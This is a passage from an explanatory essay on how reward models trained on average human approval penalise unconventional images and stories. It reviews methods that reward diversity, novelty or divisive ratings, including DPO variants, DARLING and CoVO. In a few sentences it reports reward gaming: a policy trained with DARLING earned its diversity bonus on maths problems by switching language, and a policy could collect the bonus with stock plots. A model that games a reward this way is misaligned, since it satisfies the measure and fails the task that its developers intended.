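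The bias also appears in some image generators tuned for general appeal. One is DanceFlux, a version of Flux trained partly on HPSv2.1 scores. In about 64 percent of cases, the picture it made from the unconventional prompt fitted that prompt no better than the picture it made from the ordinary caption. It drew happy faces on request but failed on most negative emotions. Playground, a tuned relative of Stable Diffusion XL, also followed unconventional prompts less often than its base model. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 tuned on PickScore showed no reliable drop in its success rate, although its pictures were still more conventionally attractive. Flux Krea, tuned to its makers' own taste, did best in the Flux family.

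### Photographs and paintings

AI pictures tend to look polished even when the user asks for roughness, so Guo and colleagues also tested photographs. They collected 2,928 from a photography dataset, all with effects such as deliberate blur, heavy grain or extreme exposure. An AI model wrote two captions for each, one that mentioned the effect and one that described only the contents. An image generator made a clean substitute from the second caption. HPSv3 scored both pictures against the caption that mentioned the effect.

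It scored the clean substitute 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale that runs from roughly 0 to 15. The gap reached 13.2 points for photographs that imitated worn or damaged film. These differences are large, but the substitutes were AI-generated and the originals were photographs, so some of the gap could come from a general tendency to score polished AI images higher. Scoring ordinary, sharp photographs against AI substitutes in the same way would show how much.

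About 10,000 paintings did little better, with an average HPSv3 score of 5.86. That would rank them tenth alongside the eleven image generators that Ma and colleagues tested. The leader, Kolors, averaged 10.55. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so their content was not hard to recognise. The ranking is only a rough guide because the generators made their pictures for a different set of prompts.

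HPSv3 gave low scores to representational paintings as well as abstract ones, so its scores may depend more on the smooth finish of modern digital images than on originality. The Americans whom Komar and Melamid polled liked traditional painting and might have disagreed with these scores.

### Is unconventional the same as original?

Guo and colleagues show that some reward models penalise departures from conventional beauty even when the user has requested them. This seriously weakens the reply that people can simply ask for strange work, though it does not show that the models penalise originality itself.

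Unattractiveness and originality are separate qualities. A dim, blurred photograph of a street may be both unattractive and commonplace, since people take millions of them by accident. A sharp, brightly lit picture of something nobody has painted before would be original, and HPSv3 might score it very highly. The researchers built their prompts from descriptions of what annotators usually mark down, and they did not measure how far any picture differed from existing ones. Their results support the critics' case only to the extent that original artists need effects most people dislike. Many do, as the history of Expressionism suggests, but not all of them do.

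In the main test, Qwen3-VL also both wrote the unconventional prompts and decided which picture fitted them, so an odd interpretation of "harsh lighting", for example, would affect both steps. The team found strong agreement between its verdicts and people's, with a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, which makes a large error unlikely. This problem matters less for the tests with photographs and faces, which did not rely on those verdicts. All the tests used images, and a reward model for stories might behave differently.

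### Objections and replies

One objection is that blur and bad lighting are technical flaws that a good image generator should avoid. Guo and colleagues answer that only clarity, among their 12 qualities, could reasonably count as a flaw, and that photographers often use blur to convey movement or emotion. This reply is convincing for requested effects, because a sharp picture is not better for a user who asked for a blurred one.

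Guo and colleagues also consider the objection that a default should please the majority. They reply that developers should not sacrifice minority users for the majority, and that many people choose AI tools because they offer so much control. They add that when a tool keeps "correcting" unusual requests, its users learn that their taste is wrong. They call this "reversed alignment" because users end up adapting to the system. The idea is plausible, but they did not test it on users. Gwern offers anecdotal support, having met people whose own prose sounded like ChatGPT because they had learned to write from it.

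The two sides disagree less about defaults than the word "authoritarianism" in Guo and colleagues' conclusion suggests. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may reasonably follow general preferences when the user hasn't said otherwise. Gwern likewise thinks there is a place for sentimental films and kitsch, and objects when a model can produce nothing else. Both would accept a conventional default if users could get something different by asking. That would not help the people Melamid had in mind, who can't ask for a kind of art they have never seen.

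The last reply is that models can please most people without losing the ability to make unconventional work. Google's image generator Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image make attractive conventional pictures and also follow requests for ugly ones. In the tests, Nano Banana's pictures changed more between the ordinary and the unconventional prompt than those of any other generator. Neither company has published enough about its training to show whether it relied less on average approval or just put more weight on following instructions. If it was the latter, developers could keep optimising for average approval and their generators could still make difficult images for people who ask.

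## Rewarding originality directly

A developer who thinks approval scores penalise original work can reward originality directly. A program then has to compare each output with other work, and the choice of comparison matters because a story can be unlike everything else a model writes and still closely resemble many published ones.

### Two older ideas

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search, a method for evolving simulated robots, had no goal. In a maze, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm would keep the robots that finish closest to the exit and alter them at random, which can trap them in a dead end near the exit. Lehman and Stanley kept the robots that ended up somewhere new. *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (2022) gives their measure as the straight-line distance between the end points of two robots' paths. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search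 with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes the general version, in which a robot's novelty is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours. An archive of past behaviour can stop the search from repeating it.

Novelty search appears to do at least as well as goal-driven search at mazes and two-legged walking, according to *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023). A maze has a limited number of places to go, so robots that keep reaching new ones should eventually find the exit. In less restricted settings the search fails to find good solutions, and later researchers added a performance goal or human guidance. Writing is about as unrestricted as a task can be, so a reward for novelty alone would mostly produce gibberish.

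In *CAN*, Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017) tried to make pictures that were new but that people would still accept as art. They drew on the psychologist Colin Martindale, who thought that artists must keep making their work more stimulating because audiences get used to it. He thought each increase should be as small as possible, because audiences dislike too much stimulation at once. Their system, the Creative Adversarial Network, trains two models against each other. A generator makes pictures, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real paintings. In the usual version, the generator succeeds by imitating existing art.

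Elgammal and colleagues also taught the discriminator to sort 75,753 paintings into 25 styles, from Early Renaissance to Pop Art. The generator then had to make pictures that the discriminator accepted as art but could not assign to a style. With K styles, and p_k as the probability that the discriminator gives to style k, the penalty for a recognisable style is:

−Σ [ (1/K) log p_k + (1 − 1/K) log(1 − p_k) ]

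This loss is lowest when the discriminator gives every style the same probability (4 percent each for 25 styles), and it grows without limit as the discriminator becomes certain of one style.

In a test with 18 online participants, people attributed the system's pictures to a human artist in 53 percent of responses, compared with 35 percent for an ordinary generator, 85 percent for Abstract Expressionist paintings and only 41 percent for paintings from the 2016 Art Basel fair. In another experiment, participants rated the system's pictures as more novel than the Art Basel ones, at 3.27 against 2.69 out of 5. However, Elgammal and colleagues had left out fair paintings with clear figures or obvious brushstrokes, so their selection of contemporary art was unusual. A picture can also be hard to classify without being new, since the discriminator might fail to classify a muddy blend of Cubism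 and Impressionism just as it would a new style. Still, the system compared its pictures with several centuries of human art, which few recent methods for language models do.

### Giving rare stories more weight

Several of these methods build on DPO, which needs no separate reward model. For each preference pair, it raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against a frozen copy of the starting model, π_ref:

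loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) multiplies this loss by the chosen story's deviation, δ, its average distance from the other stories for the same prompt. To measure distance, software turns each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar stories. Separate embeddings capture meaning and style. Within each prompt, the researchers rescale the deviations to run from 0 to 1, then multiply them so that they add up to the number of stories.

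Suppose three people answer the prompt "write a story about a dog on the moon", and each story beats a weaker one. Stories P and Q are both adventures and are 0.2 apart. Story R is about the dog's loneliness and is 0.8 from P and 0.7 from Q. Chung and colleagues would also include the weaker stories in the averages, but leaving them out simplifies the arithmetic.

| Story | Average distance from the other two | Rescaled | Final weight | Weight in ordinary DPO |
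|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (adventure) | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Q (adventure) | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R (loneliness) | 0.75 | 1 | 2.57 | 1 |

In ordinary DPO, adventures get two thirds of the weight. With deviation weights, 86 percent goes to R, the lonely dog story, and the model learns nothing from Q, although readers liked it. The rescaling causes most of this, because weights in simple proportion to distance would have given R only 44 percent. When Chung and colleagues limited the data to four stories per prompt, which gave a larger share of them a weight of zero, the quality score fell. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored the score but reduced diversity somewhat.

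The team applied the same weights to a related method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which needs no frozen copy of the model. Its loss is:

loss = −[ log π(chosen) + λ log σ( log[odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)] ) ]

Here the odds of a response are its probability divided by one minus that probability, and λ sets how much the comparison counts. ORPO trains the model both to imitate the chosen story and to favour it over the rejected one. Chung and colleagues multiplied both parts by δ, and the results followed the same pattern as for DPO.

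The stories and votes came from r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum that also supplied LitBench's data. At least half of the prompts had only two stories. Two stories are equally far from each other, so they get equal weights and the method is the same as ordinary DPO. Any gain had to come from prompts with more than two stories.

The best model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, wrote stories nearly as varied in meaning as the human ones on Reddit. A reward model trained on upvotes scored their quality close to GPT-4o's, though its scores correlated only moderately with the actual votes (rank correlation 0.51). Five of the researchers also compared sets of four story summaries without knowing which model had written them. In comparisons with GPT-4o, they thought the new model had the best story 68 percent of the time and GPT-4o 24 percent, and they found the new model's set more diverse every time.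 Against ordinary DPO, the new model led by 50 to 34 percent on quality, which could be chance, and by 62 to 26 percent on diversity. Because the judges read summaries, this test measures the quality and diversity of plots but reveals little about the prose.

Some of the variety seems to have come from ignoring the prompt. One prompt was "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." The model trained with ordinary DPO wrote four stories about rulers and heirs. The deviation-weighted model's four stories included one about a child who meets spirits while diving and one about a couple who shelter from a storm. These may be good stories, but they would disappoint a reader who wanted one about a frightened king.

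### Adding novelty and surprise

For Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, diversity is only one part of creativity. They multiply the DPO loss by a weighted sum of four scores for the chosen response:

weight = λ_d · diversity + λ_n · novelty + λ_s · surprise + λ_q · quality

Setting λ_d to 1 and the others to 0 gives the method of Chung and colleagues. Diversity is again a response's average distance from the other preferred responses to the same prompt. Surprise is high when another language model, Google's Gemma 2, gives the response a low probability. A reward model called Skywork supplies the quality score.

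The novelty score is further from the ordinary meaning of "novelty". Ismayilzada and colleagues first measure the average distance in meaning between the words in a response. They then take the absolute difference between this figure and the same figure for the other preferred responses to the prompt. A response that jumps between unrelated subjects can therefore get the same novelty score as one that sticks unusually closely to a single subject.

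The training data may matter more than the formula. Ismayilzada and colleagues assembled over 200,000 responses and ratings from more than 30 psychological tests of creativity, in which people did things like write metaphors or think of new uses for objects. Raters scored the responses for creativity, so the "chosen" response in each pair was the more creative one, not necessarily the one most people would enjoy. Ordinary DPO on this data, with none of the four scores, did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the team's measures of novelty, diversity and surprise. Developers could perhaps gain a lot just by asking raters how creative a response is instead of how much they like it. But the team trained only on responses whose creativity scores the raters fully agreed on, and concedes that this may hide real differences of opinion. Developers who do this risk losing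 divisive work when they select their training data, as the HPSv3 team did with images.

Adding each score to the training improved the model on that score, but also adding the quality score reduced the gain. Quality fell little, as measured by a reward model trained on the same ratings. In 320 blind comparisons of short texts, which covered only four prompts from one task, people judged the version trained on diversity, novelty and surprise to be more creative than all four alternatives, including GPT-4o and ordinary DPO. The version that also had the quality score did slightly less well. Ismayilzada and colleagues also noticed that their models were more likely to produce unsafe or toxic answers, even to harmless prompts.

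### Favouring the model's rarer drafts

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, leave the DPO loss alone and change which responses go into each pair. Their method, DivPO, has four steps:

- The model writes many responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
- Responses within a set percentage, ρ, of the top of the score range go into one pool, and those within ρ of the bottom go into another.
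- The chosen response is the most unusual one in the top pool.
- The rejected response is the most commonplace one in the bottom pool.

At ρ = 0, the pair is the best and the worst response, as in ordinary DPO. The researchers tried three measures of how unusual a response is: its improbability under the model itself, the rarity of its words among the other responses, and a rating from another language model.

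Suppose ρ is 30 percent and the scores run from 0 to 10. A strange story that scores 8 may well become the chosen response, even if a duller one scores 10. A strange story that scores 5 enters neither pool and has no effect. One that scores 1 enters the bottom pool, but the program will reject a more commonplace story instead if there is one. Ordinary DPO would reject the strange story if it scored lowest, so DivPO is less likely to penalise strange work with a low score, although it doesn't encourage such work.

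DivPO increased variety in a simple task. When asked to invent a person, Llama 3.1 8B used the name Astrid more than 10 percent of the time. After one form of DPO, only 8.5 percent of the names, cities and jobs in its answers were distinct, compared with 54.1 percent after the equivalent form of DivPO.

The evidence on stories is weaker than the paper's headline figure, a 74.6 percent increase in story diversity over DPO, which refers to lists of five keywords that might suit a story title. Lanchantin and colleagues then gave the lists to an unmodified Llama model, which wrote a paragraph from each. At the same setting, these stories had about 15 percent more distinct words than those from DPO's lists, but a slightly lower quality score (0.160 against 0.164). The score came from ArmoRM, the reward model that had also helped pick the keyword pairs for training, and no people judged the stories.

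DARLING, a method from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, puts difference into the reward itself. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and a classifier judges whether any two of them mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and its reward is:

reward = quality × diversity

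In one example, the policy writes four jokes about programming. Two use the same pun on "bug", so each of them differs from two of the other three and has a diversity of 2/3. The remaining two each differ from all three of the others and have a diversity of 1.

A reward for originality can keep a policy writing a story that is slightly less popular. Suppose a policy can write only stories A and B, which ten readers gave mean ratings of 6.0 and 5.8. If the reward is the mean rating alone, training always favours A. Under the DARLING formula, if the policy writes A with probability p, A earns about 6.0 × (1 − p) and B earns about 5.8 × p. These are equal when p is 51 percent. If the policy writes A more often than that, B earns more, and training shifts the policy towards B. Without a KL penalty, the policy would settle close to an even split.

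Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, using a reward model called Athene to score quality. They then measured variety with NoveltyBench, which counts how many of ten answers to a prompt are really different. The 8-billion-parameter model gave 5.28 distinct answers before training, 2.08 after training on quality alone and 5.49 with DARLING, so for this model the method mainly prevented a loss of variety. The 70-billion-parameter model's count rose from 2.95 to 4.26.

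DARLING also improved quality. On EQ-Bench, a creative-writing test that uses a chess-style rating, the smaller model scored 905 when trained with DARLING and 659 when trained on quality alone. Li and colleagues think a model that tries more kinds of answer also finds better ones. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged EQ-Bench and GPT-4o judged the other quality tests, so these results don't show whether human readers would agree.

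Adding the two scores worked about as well as multiplying them, but the choice of how to measure difference mattered more. When the team measured difference by unusual four-word sequences instead of by meaning, the smaller model gave only 3.59 distinct answers. With this measure, the policy also sometimes earned the bonus on maths problems by switching to another language.

### Originality as improbability

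Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, propose a score called CoVO, short for "context-based value and originality". They begin with mutual information, which measures how much more probable a request x makes an output y:

I(x, y) = log p(y|x) − log p(y)

They give the two terms separate weights, λ₁ and λ₂. A language model can easily supply the probability of an output given a request, but p(y), its probability without any request, is harder to compute. They therefore use Bayes' theorem to replace log p(y) with log p(y|x) + log p(x) − log p(x|y). The term log p(x) is the same for every output, so they drop it. Writing λ_v for λ₂ and λ_o for λ₂ − λ₁ gives:

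score = λ_v log p(x|y) − λ_o log p(y|x)

The first part measures value and is high when the request is easy to guess from the output. The second measures originality and is high when the output was an unlikely response to the request. A sad poem about the sea would score well on both if it were recognisable as one but unlike the poem the model usually writes. The researchers calculate both parts using probabilities from a frozen copy of the starting model. For the first, they add a question such as "How would you describe this text?" after the output and compute how probable the request is as an answer.

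Franceschelli and Musolesi set both weights to 1 in all their experiments. By Bayes' theorem, the exact score is then log p(x) − log p(y), so the best output is the least probable text, whatever the request was. In practice the terms don't cancel exactly, because the researchers average each one over its own length, which makes each word of a short request count for more than each word of a long poem, and because the added question changes the estimate of value. With equal weights, the theory alone does not guarantee a link between poem and request, so the link depends on these adjustments.

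Franceschelli and Musolesi used CoVO to train a Llama model to write poems in a requested style and tone, then compared the results with about 84,000 public-domain poems from Project Gutenberg. On requests that were not in the training set, the longest passage that any generated poem shared with an existing one fell from 68 tokens, or word pieces, to 6. The average fell only from 5.9 to 4.9, so the large drop reflects a few cases of copying at most. In automatic checks, the poems matched the requested tone slightly better but broke the rules of their form more often. Training did not significantly change the model's scores for value and originality. No people judged the poems, and the researchers leave a comparison with human judgement to future work. A different Llama model trained with CoVO improved in both variety and quality on NoveltyBench, with quality scored by the Skywork reward model.

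### Different from what?

| Method | What it compares each output with | Source of quality in training | Judge of quality in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation-weighted DPO and ORPO | Other people's stories for the same prompt | Reddit votes | Reward model trained on votes; for DPO, also five of the researchers |
| Creative Preference Optimization | Other people's answers to the same prompt; for surprise, a language model's probabilities | Creativity ratings, sometimes with a reward model | Reward models; people in a small test of overall creativity |
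| DivPO | The model's other outputs | Reward model for stories; a format check for invented people | Reward model |
| DARLING | The model's other outputs | Reward model | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| CoVO | A frozen model's probabilities | How easy the request is to guess | Automatic checks for poems; reward model on NoveltyBench |

Most of these methods reward diversity, or something close to it. They compare an output with a handful of others for the same prompt and don't check whether it resembles a published book. In the example of the dog on the moon, story R would keep its weight of 2.57 even if its author had copied it from a well-known picture book. R would also still get most of the weight if it were the usual tale and P and Q had both used an idea that nobody had published before.

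Some of the resulting outputs are more varied but not noticeably more original. When asked for one shop to try first for a leather wallet, the larger Llama model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. For the story title "The Eyes of the World", 16 keyword lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, with "witness" in 11 of the lists. The DivPO model used 58 different words, but they included stock fantasy words such as "prophecy", "enigmatic" and "mystical".

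Diversity training could still lead to originality indirectly. A model's most frequent outputs are often clichés, so making them less frequent may leave more room for other ideas. The EQ-Bench results offer some evidence for this. Against models with similar overall ratings, the smaller DARLING model did best on the criteria "Interesting and Original" and "Avoids Cliche". These scores come from only one AI judge, but it was at least assessing originality and not just counting differences. However, a policy that writes eight drafts per prompt can get the full diversity bonus with eight different stock plots.

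CoVO and the surprise score come closer to measuring originality. A language model gives a high probability to text it has memorised, so a low probability is some evidence that an output is not a copy. Franceschelli and Musolesi also argue that a trained model is a compressed version of its training data, which would make improbable text novel as well as unexpected. But text can also be improbable because it contains a mistake or comes from an obscure poem that the model never learned well, and a new idea in plain words may be quite probable word by word.

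None of the five language-model methods rewards distance from a collection of existing work during training. The Project Gutenberg comparison measures this distance, but only after training. *Beyond Memorization* measures the share of short word sequences that never occur in the training data. This share could in principle serve as a reward, but calculating it requires access to the training data, which many developers don't publish, and a retelling of *Hamlet* in new wording would score as highly original.

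### Approval as the measure of quality

Methods that reward originality often still favour approval through their quality score. DivPO picks its chosen response only from drafts that score near the top of the reward model's range, and DARLING multiplies a draft's diversity by its reward-model score. Suppose a difficult story scores 0.2 for quality and differs from all seven other drafts, while a pleasant one scores 0.8 but differs from only three. DARLING gives the difficult story 0.2 and the pleasant one 0.34. If reward models for fiction score unconventional work as HPSv3 scores unconventional pictures, these methods will mostly add variety among conventional stories.

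Creative Preference Optimization partly avoids this because its training pairs come from creativity ratings. CoVO avoids it during training because its value term involves no human preferences. But that term measures only how well an output fits the request, so a clumsy limerick about a cat can score as high on it as a brilliant one.

Several methods from 2026 focus on judging quality better and do less to measure difference. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, complain that language models favour safe, predictable wording, yet their reward contains no term for originality. A judge model, trained partly on LitBench, compares each draft with another for the same prompt, and the policy gains 2 points for a win and loses 2 for a defeat. It is also penalised for writing a piece of the wrong length, a long piece without a plan or a short piece with one. However, the judge writes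 its own criteria for each prompt, so a request for something strange might lead to criteria that favour strangeness.

*RISE-RL* (2026), which trains a model against written criteria, reports a 5.8 percent gain in diversity on creative writing over the starting model, and better quality on every dimension tested. Ordinary training against such criteria made coherence and style worse. The diversity figure again comes from comparing groups of six responses to the same prompt.

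*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model from the Chinese company Alibaba that includes originality as an explicit criterion. The model writes an analysis of two story continuations, covering criteria such as coherence, originality and emotional engagement, and then picks the better one. Its training began with more than 4,000 pairs judged by professional screenwriters, and it agrees with human judges 68 percent of the time.

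Unlike a comparison between eight drafts, such a judge could recognise a stale premise even if no other draft for the prompt used it, because the underlying model was trained on a great deal of fiction. However, the screenwriters recorded only which continuation was better overall, so the 68 percent figure does not measure how well the judge recognises originality or how much originality counts in its verdicts. The team also added pairs judged by several AI models, but only where all the models agreed on the winner, which probably left out many of the stories that divide opinion.

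## Rewarding work that divides its audience

A reader who dislikes a short story loses a few minutes, while one who loves it may remember it for years. A story that some people love may therefore be worth more than one that everybody tolerates. Most of the methods described so far average away disagreement between readers or filter it out of the training data, but a few people would count it in a work's favour.

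The case for rewarding divisive work is strongest when readers can choose between drafts. Suppose a chatbot shows three drafts like story B, which four readers in ten rate 10 and the other six rate 3. If a reader's opinion of one draft doesn't predict their opinion of the others, they have a 78 percent chance (1 − 0.6³) of loving at least one, and their favourite scores 8.5 on average. With three drafts like story A, which everyone rates 6, the favourite scores 6. The advantage disappears if the same four readers love all three divisive drafts, or if the chatbot shows only one. In either case, a reader's favourite scores 5.8 on average, slightly less than with story A.

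### A bonus for spread and a reward for the top ratings

A variance bonus adds a multiple of the spread of a work's ratings to their average:

score = mean + λ × standard deviation

The weight λ is how many points of average rating the developer would give up for one more point of spread. If ten readers rate a piece and the cut-off is 30 percent, an upper-tail reward is the mean of the three highest ratings.

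Two more invented stories show how these rewards differ. Story C gets five 10s and five 1s. The other story reverses story B's ratings, replacing each rating r with 11 − r, so six readers give it an 8 and four give it a 1.

| Story | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Mean of top 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten 6s | 6.0 | 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6 |
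| B | four 10s, six 3s | 5.8 | 3.43 | 6.14 | 7.51 | 10 |
| B reversed | six 8s, four 1s | 5.2 | 3.43 | 5.54 | 6.91 | 8 |
| C | five 10s, five 1s | 5.5 | 4.50 | 5.95 | 7.75 | 10 |

B's mean is 0.2 lower than A's but its spread is 3.43 higher, so B scores higher than A once λ exceeds 0.2/3.43, or 0.058. Once λ exceeds 0.28, C scores higher than B, although half of C's readers gave it the lowest possible rating. A developer who wants B to score highest therefore has to set λ between 0.058 and 0.28, and other stories would need a different range.

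Reversing B's ratings leaves its variance unchanged. Four devoted readers and six cool ones produce the same spread as four hostile readers and six who enjoyed the story, so variance alone doesn't distinguish devotion from dislike. The two versions in the table still have different means, but two stories can match in both mean and variance. A story with two 9s and eight 4s has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, as does a story with two 1s and eight 6s. The bonus gives them the same score at every value of λ, though only the first has admirers.

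A large bonus for disagreement can even reward the model for displeasing one reader in ten instead of pleasing all of them. If ten readers each give a story a 10, it scores 10 whatever λ is. If one of them gives it a 1 instead, the mean drops to 9.1 and the standard deviation rises to 2.7, so the total is above 10 for any λ greater than a third.

The upper-tail reward avoids these mistakes. It gives 7.3 to the story with two 9s and 6 to the one with two 1s, and a hostile reader doesn't raise a story's score. However, it doesn't count harm to readers outside the top group. B and C both score 10, and B would still score 10 if its six less enthusiastic readers had found it unbearable. This matters if a story humiliates those readers, though it may not matter much if it only bores them.

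Mixing the two kinds of average partly solves this problem. If the average of the top 30 percent has weight w and the ordinary mean has weight 1 − w, B beats A when w exceeds 0.048 and beats C at every w below 1. The range that favours B is much wider than under the variance bonus because C's hostile readers now only lower its score.

The cut-off also decides how small a following can count. If one reader in ten gives a story a 10 and the others give it a 3, its top 30 percent averages 5.3, which is below story A's 6. With a 10 percent cut-off, it would score 10. But a smaller top group makes the reward more sensitive to careless ratings. Two accidental 10s would raise story A's mean from 6 to 6.8 and its top-30-percent score from 6 to 8.7. A story may also score well only because it happened to reach people who give everything a 9.

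### Who has tried it

No published project appears to have trained a creative model on either reward. Recent work still rewards differences between drafts. *Creative Priming* (November 2026) multiplies a reward model's quality score by a draft's distance from the other drafts for the same prompt, with an optional third factor for distance from a reference model. The quality score is a single number, and the formula does not account for how much readers disagreed.

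Both rewards need several people to rate each work on a scale, and the developer has to keep each person's rating. Head-to-head choices would not support either reward, because they don't record how much each reader liked a work. In *Ideas for benchmarking LLM creativity*, Gwern describes asking the developer of a major image generator how much of the variation in its ratings came from individual taste. The developer had no idea and did not know whether the company was keeping the information needed to find out.

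The closest real examples come from research funding. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranks grant applications mainly by reviewers' average score, which critics say favours safe projects. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked biomedical scientists who had won NIH grants to rank four real projects for funding. Each scientist saw the projects' titles and abstracts, with 30 invented review scores for each project. The researchers assigned the scores at random, so they could measure how much the scientists cared about the average and how much about the spread.

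The scientists would accept an average score 0.1 points lower, on a nine-point scale, for one more unit of variance in reviewers' scores. They also liked projects with a few very high scores, but still valued variance after the researchers allowed for this. Scientists whose own field was closest to a project's valued disagreement most. A separate group, who had to cut a portfolio of projects to fit a smaller budget, tended to cut the ones that had divided reviewers. Carson and colleagues estimate that using the scientists' preferences would reverse about 5 percent of funding decisions, or 10 percent if only the closest experts' preferences were used.

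With the same exchange rate, Story C would win among the invented stories, which is an awkward result. Its variance of 20.25 would raise its score to 7.53, while Story B's variance of 11.76 would add 1.18 points and raise its score to 6.98. The comparison is rough because the scales differ and C is an extreme case. The scientists also showed no special liking for projects that split reviewers into two camps, beyond what the variance explained.

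Some funders already use an extreme upper-tail rule, in which a reviewer can play a "golden ticket", or wildcard, to fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. According to Science|Business, Denmark's Villum Foundation piloted the idea in 2017 and found that a sizeable share of the winning projects would have been rejected under a consensus-based system. By October 2025, the Villum and Volkswagen foundations were using wildcards in at least some funding calls, as EUI Library's *Wildcard in the review panel* (2025) notes, and the US National Science Foundation was working towards them.

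Golden tickets avoid a problem with ratings, which is that a rater can give any number of stories a 10. A reviewer with a single ticket has to decide which proposal deserves it. Developers could copy this by letting each reader choose one favourite from a batch of 20 stories, which would also cancel out differences between generous and strict raters.

Reviewers who disagree about a grant, however, are partly disagreeing about whether the research will work, and the results may eventually show who was right, while two readers who disagree about a story can both be right about their own experience of it. A funder also supports many projects, so one breakthrough can make up for several failures and benefit people who opposed it, but a user who gets a bad story from a chatbot gains nothing from another user's enjoyment.

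### Does a divided audience mark merit?

A variance bonus makes sense only if disagreement is evidence of value. The most direct test also comes from research funding. Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, followed 227 funded biomedical projects. Projects with better average scores later received more citations, but reviewer disagreement did not predict citations.

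This is weaker evidence against the proposal than it appears, because the researchers could study only projects that had won funding on their average score. The spread of a project's scores was closely related to its worst score (a correlation of 0.80) and hardly at all to its best (0.05). The disputed projects were mostly ones that the panel liked but somebody disliked, as in the reversed version of story B. A project that one reviewer loved and the rest found mediocre would rarely have won funding, so the study can't show how such projects turn out.

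There is some evidence that originality in creative work divides people. Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot compared 523 audience evaluations of films that premiered at the Sundance festival between 2015 and 2022, most of them by industry insiders, critics and enthusiasts. The University of Utah's *The fate of novel ideas* reports that the more novel films drew a wider range of opinions. For business ideas from the television programme *Shark Tank*, one group of people rated novelty and another rated value, and the more novel ideas again drew a wider range of opinions. The project also covered abstract art and unusual sandwiches, according to Nautilus' *Why We Reject New Ideas*.

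Johnson and Proudfoot think people judge familiar things against shared reference points but must rely on their own knowledge and tastes to judge anything new. They also found that people take mixed reviews of an idea as a bad sign and become less willing to support it. A bonus for variance in ratings would directly counteract that habit.

Two studies of scientific work found no sign that novelty divides reviewers. *Is novel research worth doing?*, which used peer reviews from *Cell* and a group of physics journals, found about the same amount of disagreement at every level of novelty. Its measure of disagreement counted each reviewer's recommendation only as positive or not positive, so it could have missed differences in enthusiasm. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* examined research proposals and found that the most novel ones got lower scores, with no change in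 spread. If original stories behaved like those proposals, optimising for average approval would still penalise them, but a bonus for variance in ratings would not help them.

Even if originality divides readers, a divided audience may be weak evidence of originality. Suppose one story in ten is highly original, and that half of the original stories divide readers, as do a fifth of the others. Out of 1,000 stories, 50 original ones and 180 others would divide readers. If each of these earned a bonus, only 22 percent of the bonuses would go to original stories. That is better than the 10 percent expected from choosing at random, but most of the bonuses would still go to stories that divided readers for some other reason.

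### Photographs with a wide spread of votes

Amateur photography provides a much larger set of ratings. *AVA* (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012) contains about 255,000 photographs from DPChallenge, a website where members enter themed contests and score one another's pictures from 1 to 10. Each photograph received between 78 and 549 votes, averaging 210, so the spread of its scores was far easier to measure than for a story with ten readers.

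Murray and colleagues compared photographs with similar average scores but high or low variance. High-variance photographs seemed more likely to be "edgy or subject to interpretation", while low-variance ones tended to have conventional styles or subjects. The average seemed to depend on how well the photographer had carried out the idea. The researchers therefore sorted photographs into four groups, one of which is poor and unconventional. If they are right, variance is a sign of unconventional work, good or bad, so a developer who rewards it would also have to set a minimum standard of quality.

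This part of the study was an informal inspection and did not measure originality separately. The photograph it singles out was an entry for a contest called "Faceless". Its scores averaged 5.46, with a variance of 5.27, which the study describes as very high. Comments suggested that many voters found the photograph funny and others may have found it rude, so the disagreement may have had more to do with manners than with innovation.

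Its standard deviation was 2.3. This equals 0.51 on the scale Amendola and colleagues use for films, below their threshold of 0.64 for a polarised work. Most photographs' votes had a single peak around the average. A split like story C's, with half the readers at each end of the scale, would be very unusual on DPChallenge, so a variance bonus there would mostly reward mild disagreement.

The contest rules also affected the spread. Many of the contests with the lowest variance were "free studies", in which photographers could submit anything. Murray and colleagues suspect that specific themes cause more disagreement because voters differ over whether a picture fits the theme. A similar effect could mislead a developer who asks raters to judge stories against a prompt. Raters may disagree about a story that half follows the prompt because only some of them care about this, and the bonus would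 then reward the story for not fully following the prompt.

Some subjects also divide people more than others. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* cites earlier figures for how closely one person's ratings match the average of everyone else's: 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes and 0.31 for works of art. An image generator trained with a variance bonus could therefore get more reward by switching from portraits to paintings, even if the paintings were conventional. Comparing images only with others made for the same prompt would reduce this problem, though a vague prompt still lets the model choose the subject.

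### Middling averages and the ends of the scale

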